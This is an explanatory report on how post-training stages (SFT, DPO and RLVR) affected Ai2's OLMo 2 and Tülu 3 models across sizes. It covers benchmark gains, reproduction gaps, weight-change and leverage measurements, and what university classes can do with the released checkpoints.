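RLVR raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on Tülu 3 8B and left it at 93.5 per cent on the 70B model. The simplest explanation is that the 70B model already solved most of the problems and had few left to learn from. But the 70B run also stayed very close to its starting point, so the training settings may explain the missing gain as much as the model's size does.

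Across all seven models, the gain on MATH does not track model size. In the table below, "mixed" means GSM8K, MATH and checkable instructions together.

| Model | Algorithm | Rounds of RLVR | Problems in the last round | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | GRPO | 2 | MATH only | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | PPO | 3 | MATH only | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | PPO | 1 | MATH only | — | 7.4 |
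| OLMo 2 7B | PPO | 1 | Mixed | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | GRPO | 1 | Mixed | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | PPO | 1 | Mixed | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | PPO | 1 | Mixed | 0.0 | — |

The three models that finished on MATH alone gained 4.0 to 7.4 points on it, while the three others with known scores gained 1.7 to 2.9. The first group includes both the smallest and the largest model. The choice of problems predicts the gain better than the number of parameters does, though Ai2 did not plan these runs as an experiment and seven models are too few to be sure.

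The gains on GSM8K shrink as the starting score rises, which is consistent with a ceiling effect. Some of the smallest gains may be noise. The test has 1,319 questions, so the 32B model's gain of 1.9 points has a standard error of about 1.3 if the two scores are independent. The 1B model's gain of 9.3 points is much too large to be explained by noise of that size.

Safety scores fell after DPO in seven of the eight models with figures, and reinforcement learning lowered them further in six. OLMo 2 32B had the largest drop from reinforcement learning, 6.0 points, which cancelled its gains on other scores. Its average stayed flat but would have risen by 0.7 without the safety score. So the slight recovery in Tülu 3 405B and Olmo 3.1 32B isn't a general property of large models. Safety scores also depend on the testing software. According to Ai2's announcement, *OLMo 2 32B*, the scores of the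 7B and 13B models improved after the laboratory found a bug in its evaluation tools.

### What else differs besides size

The starting model matters a great deal. Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B are almost the same size and went through the same stages, but Tülu finished 11.2 points higher on MATH and 10.1 higher on IFEval. The MATH gap is wider than the 6.7 points between OLMo 2's 7B and 13B models. Tülu began from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was pretrained on different data from OLMo 2. The preference pairs also differed, because Ai2 removed models with certain licences from the pool that wrote OLMo 2's pairs.

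Pretraining can also produce gains that look like the effects of post-training. In one test, Ai2 trained a 7B model near the end of pretraining on a blend of general web text and about 200 million tokens of mathematics. The score on a 200-question sample of GSM8K rose from 28.5 to 63.5. No later stage changed any of these models' GSM8K scores nearly as much. The data for this part of OLMo 2's pretraining included GSM8K's own training problems. A base model of the same size without such data would start lower and might gain more from SFT.

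Comparisons between different companies' models of about one billion parameters support the same conclusion. On the public page for OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 reports that the model scored 20.7 on MATH and 68.3 on GSM8K, while Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 40.3 and 35.0. Gemma's lower score on grade-school problems than on competition problems is odd, so the prompt format may have hurt it on one of the tests. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 41.7 and OLMo 2 1B averaged 42.7, but both average 37.7 when the safety score is excluded.

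The data and tuning also changed with model size. For OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Ai2 used an SFT mixture of 939,104 prompts. For the 1B and 32B models, it reduced this to 866,138 by removing mathematics problems on which five generated answers had no majority and examples that mentioned a model's knowledge cutoff date. It built separate preference sets for the different sizes so that each could include responses from a model like the one being trained. It tried five DPO learning rates at 7B and 13B, and tuned the 32B model separately after releasing those two.

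The 1B and 32B models come closest to a matched pair. They share the filtered SFT mixture, GRPO, a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for reinforcement learning and 16 responses per prompt, and their DPO learning rates are close. DPO's gain on GSM8K was nearly identical in the two models, but its gain on MATH was twelve times larger at 32B. This is the best evidence here that size changes what a model learns from preference pairs. The pair is less useful for judging reinforcement learning, because the 1B model had an extra round and a KL coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of the 32B model's, so it was freer to move away from its starting policy. The 32B model was also pretrained on more text, 6 trillion tokens against 4 trillion for the 1B, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, the page for the base model.

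### Running the 1B recipe outside Ai2

Two 2026 studies re-ran parts of OLMo 2 1B's post-training with Ai2's published data and settings. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues studied whether one can tell from a finished model which documents it was trained on. They repeated the last part of pretraining with several thousand documents inserted, then applied SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR to both this model and a version without the inserted documents.

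The scale is large for a class but small for a laboratory. SFT made two passes over 861,812 examples in 13,466 updates, and DPO made one pass over 371,767 pairs in 2,905 updates. Each ran on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Reinforcement learning used sixteen, twelve for training and four for generating responses. Each step took 48 prompts and generated 16 responses to each, so a full round of 2,604 steps produced about 2 million responses. Li's shorter Countdown runs learned from 9,600 responses.

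Ai2 has released more about this model than most developers release about theirs, but Banaei and colleagues still found gaps:

- The checkpoint from which Ai2 started its own SFT run is not public.
- The logged settings and the exact version of the code for the RLVR runs are not public either.
- The names of Ai2's RLVR experiments give learning rates of 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> and 9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, while its published commands use 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Banaei and colleagues followed the commands.
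- In the last part of pretraining, a configuration file sets one small penalty to 10<sup>−5</sup>, but the training program ignores the file and uses 10<sup>−4</sup>.

Banaei and colleagues' own run also departed from the recipe. Their SFT averaged the loss, the default in that version of the code, whereas Ai2 summed it, which had scored higher in Ai2's 7B tests. The configuration alone is therefore not enough to reproduce a run, because defaults and code versions also change the result.

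The measurements track traces of the inserted documents, which show how much of its earlier training a 1B model keeps. Training on a document once had made it slightly more likely under the model. On average, 70 per cent of that increase remained after SFT and 89 per cent at the end of the recipe. The measurements don't include benchmark scores, so they don't show whether the re-run matched Ai2's released model in ability.

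Ai2's own attempts to repeat its work also came close but didn't match exactly. In the documentation for its training code, Ai2 describes a second DPO run for Tülu 3 8B as roughly on par with the original and warns that results vary with the random seed. Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction* gives "(almost) the exact command" for the SFT run, on 64 GPUs, but Lambert and colleagues describe a run on 32. The number of GPUs shouldn't matter if the total batch size stays the same, but a student can't tell what else may differ from the original command.

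### How far each stage moves the weights

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared released checkpoints from before and after each stage. The first measurement is the size of the change relative to the size of the weights:

$$\text{relative change}=\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights, and the double bars denote its length as a vector. The second measurement, which Shiromani calls leverage, is the KL divergence that the trained change causes in the model's next-token predictions, divided by the KL divergence that a random change of the same size causes, both calculated for very small steps. A leverage of 1 means that training moved the outputs no more than a random change would. KL divergence grows with the square of a small step, so a random change would have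 to be about 38 times as large to match an update with a leverage of 1,452.

| Model | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Leverage of DPO | Leverage of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | — | 0.085% | 0.053% | 1,452 | 563 |
| Olmo 3 7B, direct answers | 16.2% | 0.088% | 0.108% | 6,165 | 665 |
| Olmo 3 7B, long reasoning | 15.0% | 0.038% | 0.081% | 3,304 | 410 |
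| Tülu 3 8B | — | 0.084% | 0.071% | 22,570 | 621 |

For Olmo 3, SFT moved the weights between about 180 and 400 times as far as DPO, but its leverage was only between 5 and 6. DPO and reinforcement learning make tiny changes in directions that strongly affect the outputs. The pattern holds at 1B as well as at 7B and 8B. DPO moved OLMo 2 1B and Tülu 3 8B by almost the same fraction of their weights, and reinforcement learning's leverage stayed between 410 and 665 in all four. DPO's leverage varied fifteenfold, so stages with the same name can differ a lot in how strongly they change a model's behavior.

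Shiromani also trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the model in Stanford's project, with DPO on UltraFeedback for 600 updates of eight pairs each. The weights moved 0.032 per cent at a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, 0.29 per cent at 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and 3.0 per cent at 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. This movement grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate and to the square root of the number of updates. By that rule, the stuck Stanford pair's run of 160 updates at 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> would have moved the weights by about 0.007 per cent, a thirteenth of the distance DPO moved OLMo 2 1B's weights. The estimate ignores differences in batch size and schedule, but it makes undertraining look more likely.

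Rounding in bfloat16 can make the problem worse, and turning on a trainer's mixed-precision option doesn't prevent this if the student loaded the model in bfloat16. In Shiromani's 0.5B runs without a 32-bit copy of the weights, 99 per cent of the weights never changed at a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, and about 90 per cent never changed at 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. With the copy, the model moved between 1.5 and 14 times as far at these two rates.

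### Why a toy DPO run differs from Ai2's

Shiromani ran Ai2's full DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B, starting from the released SFT checkpoint. Two runs with different data orders each took 8.6 hours on two H100 GPUs. Their weight changes were within 1 per cent of the released model's in size and within 4 per cent in leverage, a measure of how much the outputs change. This is good evidence that an outsider can repeat the stage, though it covers only one model and leverage doesn't measure whether the outputs get better.

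A typical class recipe started from the same checkpoint and used the standard DPO loss, β at 0.1, UltraFeedback and batches of eight. After the same amount of movement, it had only about a fifth of the leverage of Ai2's recipe. To find the cause, Shiromani restored Ai2's settings and removed one part at a time, running 600 of the 2,955 updates. Switching back to the standard loss cut leverage by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3. Using UltraFeedback instead of Ai2's pairs cut it by a factor of 1.8, and shortening the maximum text length made no difference. In a separate test with Ai2's loss and data, batches of eight gave a fifth to a quarter of the full recipe's leverage, and batches of 128 came within 20 per cent of it.

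The effect of batch size depends on the loss. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B with the standard loss, raising the batch size from 8 to 128 made almost no difference. A student who tests batch size in the usual class setup would conclude that it doesn't matter, and could then lose much of the effect by keeping a small batch after switching to Ai2's loss. Gradient accumulation makes large batches possible on a small GPU, and Shiromani used it to reach a batch size of 128 while processing four pairs at a time.

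### What a class gains from the released data and checkpoints

One DPO run on the full OLMo 2 1B preference mixture takes about 17 H100-hours, less than the 24 that Stanford's CS336 staff allow for SFT alone in their optional assignment. A class that does this run can compare its result with a known one, which few class projects can do. If the code is right, the weights should move by about 0.085 per cent. At the end of Shiromani's runs, the model preferred the chosen response in roughly two-thirds of training pairs.

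The best starting point is the checkpoint Ai2 used, *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* (2025). Ohio State's teams train on the same preference mixture but start from a Llama model. Ai2 made some of the pairs on-policy by sampling responses from its own OLMo 2 models. Those responses are off-policy for a Llama model, so the students lose part of the mixture's benefit. Their project is still a good way to learn about mixed data, but a weak DPO result from it is little evidence about Ai2's recipe.

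A class can also learn a good deal without training anything. Ai2 has released the base, SFT, DPO and final models at all four OLMo 2 sizes. The 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, so a student with a 24-gigabyte A10G can run both it and the 1B model. The student could give every stage of both models the same 800 prompts and measure response length, refusals of harmless requests, agreement under pressure and variety of responses. Separate refusal rates would explain, for instance, why the 1B model's safety score fell 5.6 points over the pipeline.

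Checkpoints saved during the reinforcement-learning stage let a class plot a curve that it couldn't afford to produce itself. Ai2 says it saved the 1B model every 20 steps during RLVR, while Shiromani worked with 13 checkpoints, 200 steps apart. Even 13 are enough to plot GSM8K scores beside a skill that the program doesn't reward, and to see whether that skill declines as the GSM8K scores rise.

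Comparing stored checkpoints can understate how many weights DPO changes. After DPO, 48 per cent of OLMo 2 1B's weights are identical to those of the SFT model, mostly because Ai2 stores the model in a 16-bit format. Shiromani's re-runs changed nearly all the weights in 32-bit precision, but about 48 per cent returned to their old values when rounded to 16 bits.

Ai2's code also runs on small models, and its *Supervised finetuning (SFT)* lists a test script for one GPU and the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The script launches through Beaker, Ai2's job scheduler, so a student has to extract the underlying command first. Even then, scores may not match exactly, because Ai2 has not released all the internal tools it used to compare its re-run of Tülu 3 8B with the original.

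Reinforcement learning at Ai2's scale, with about 2 million responses per round, remains beyond a class budget, as does the long search that produced the preference mixture. Students can train on the mixture, but this won't teach them how to carry out such a search. They also can't use OLMo 2 to test what happens below one billion parameters, because Ai2 released no smaller version. A class with a half-billion-parameter model could still borrow the design by running the same stages on both the 1B model and its own, with the same pairs and tests, and comparing the gains.
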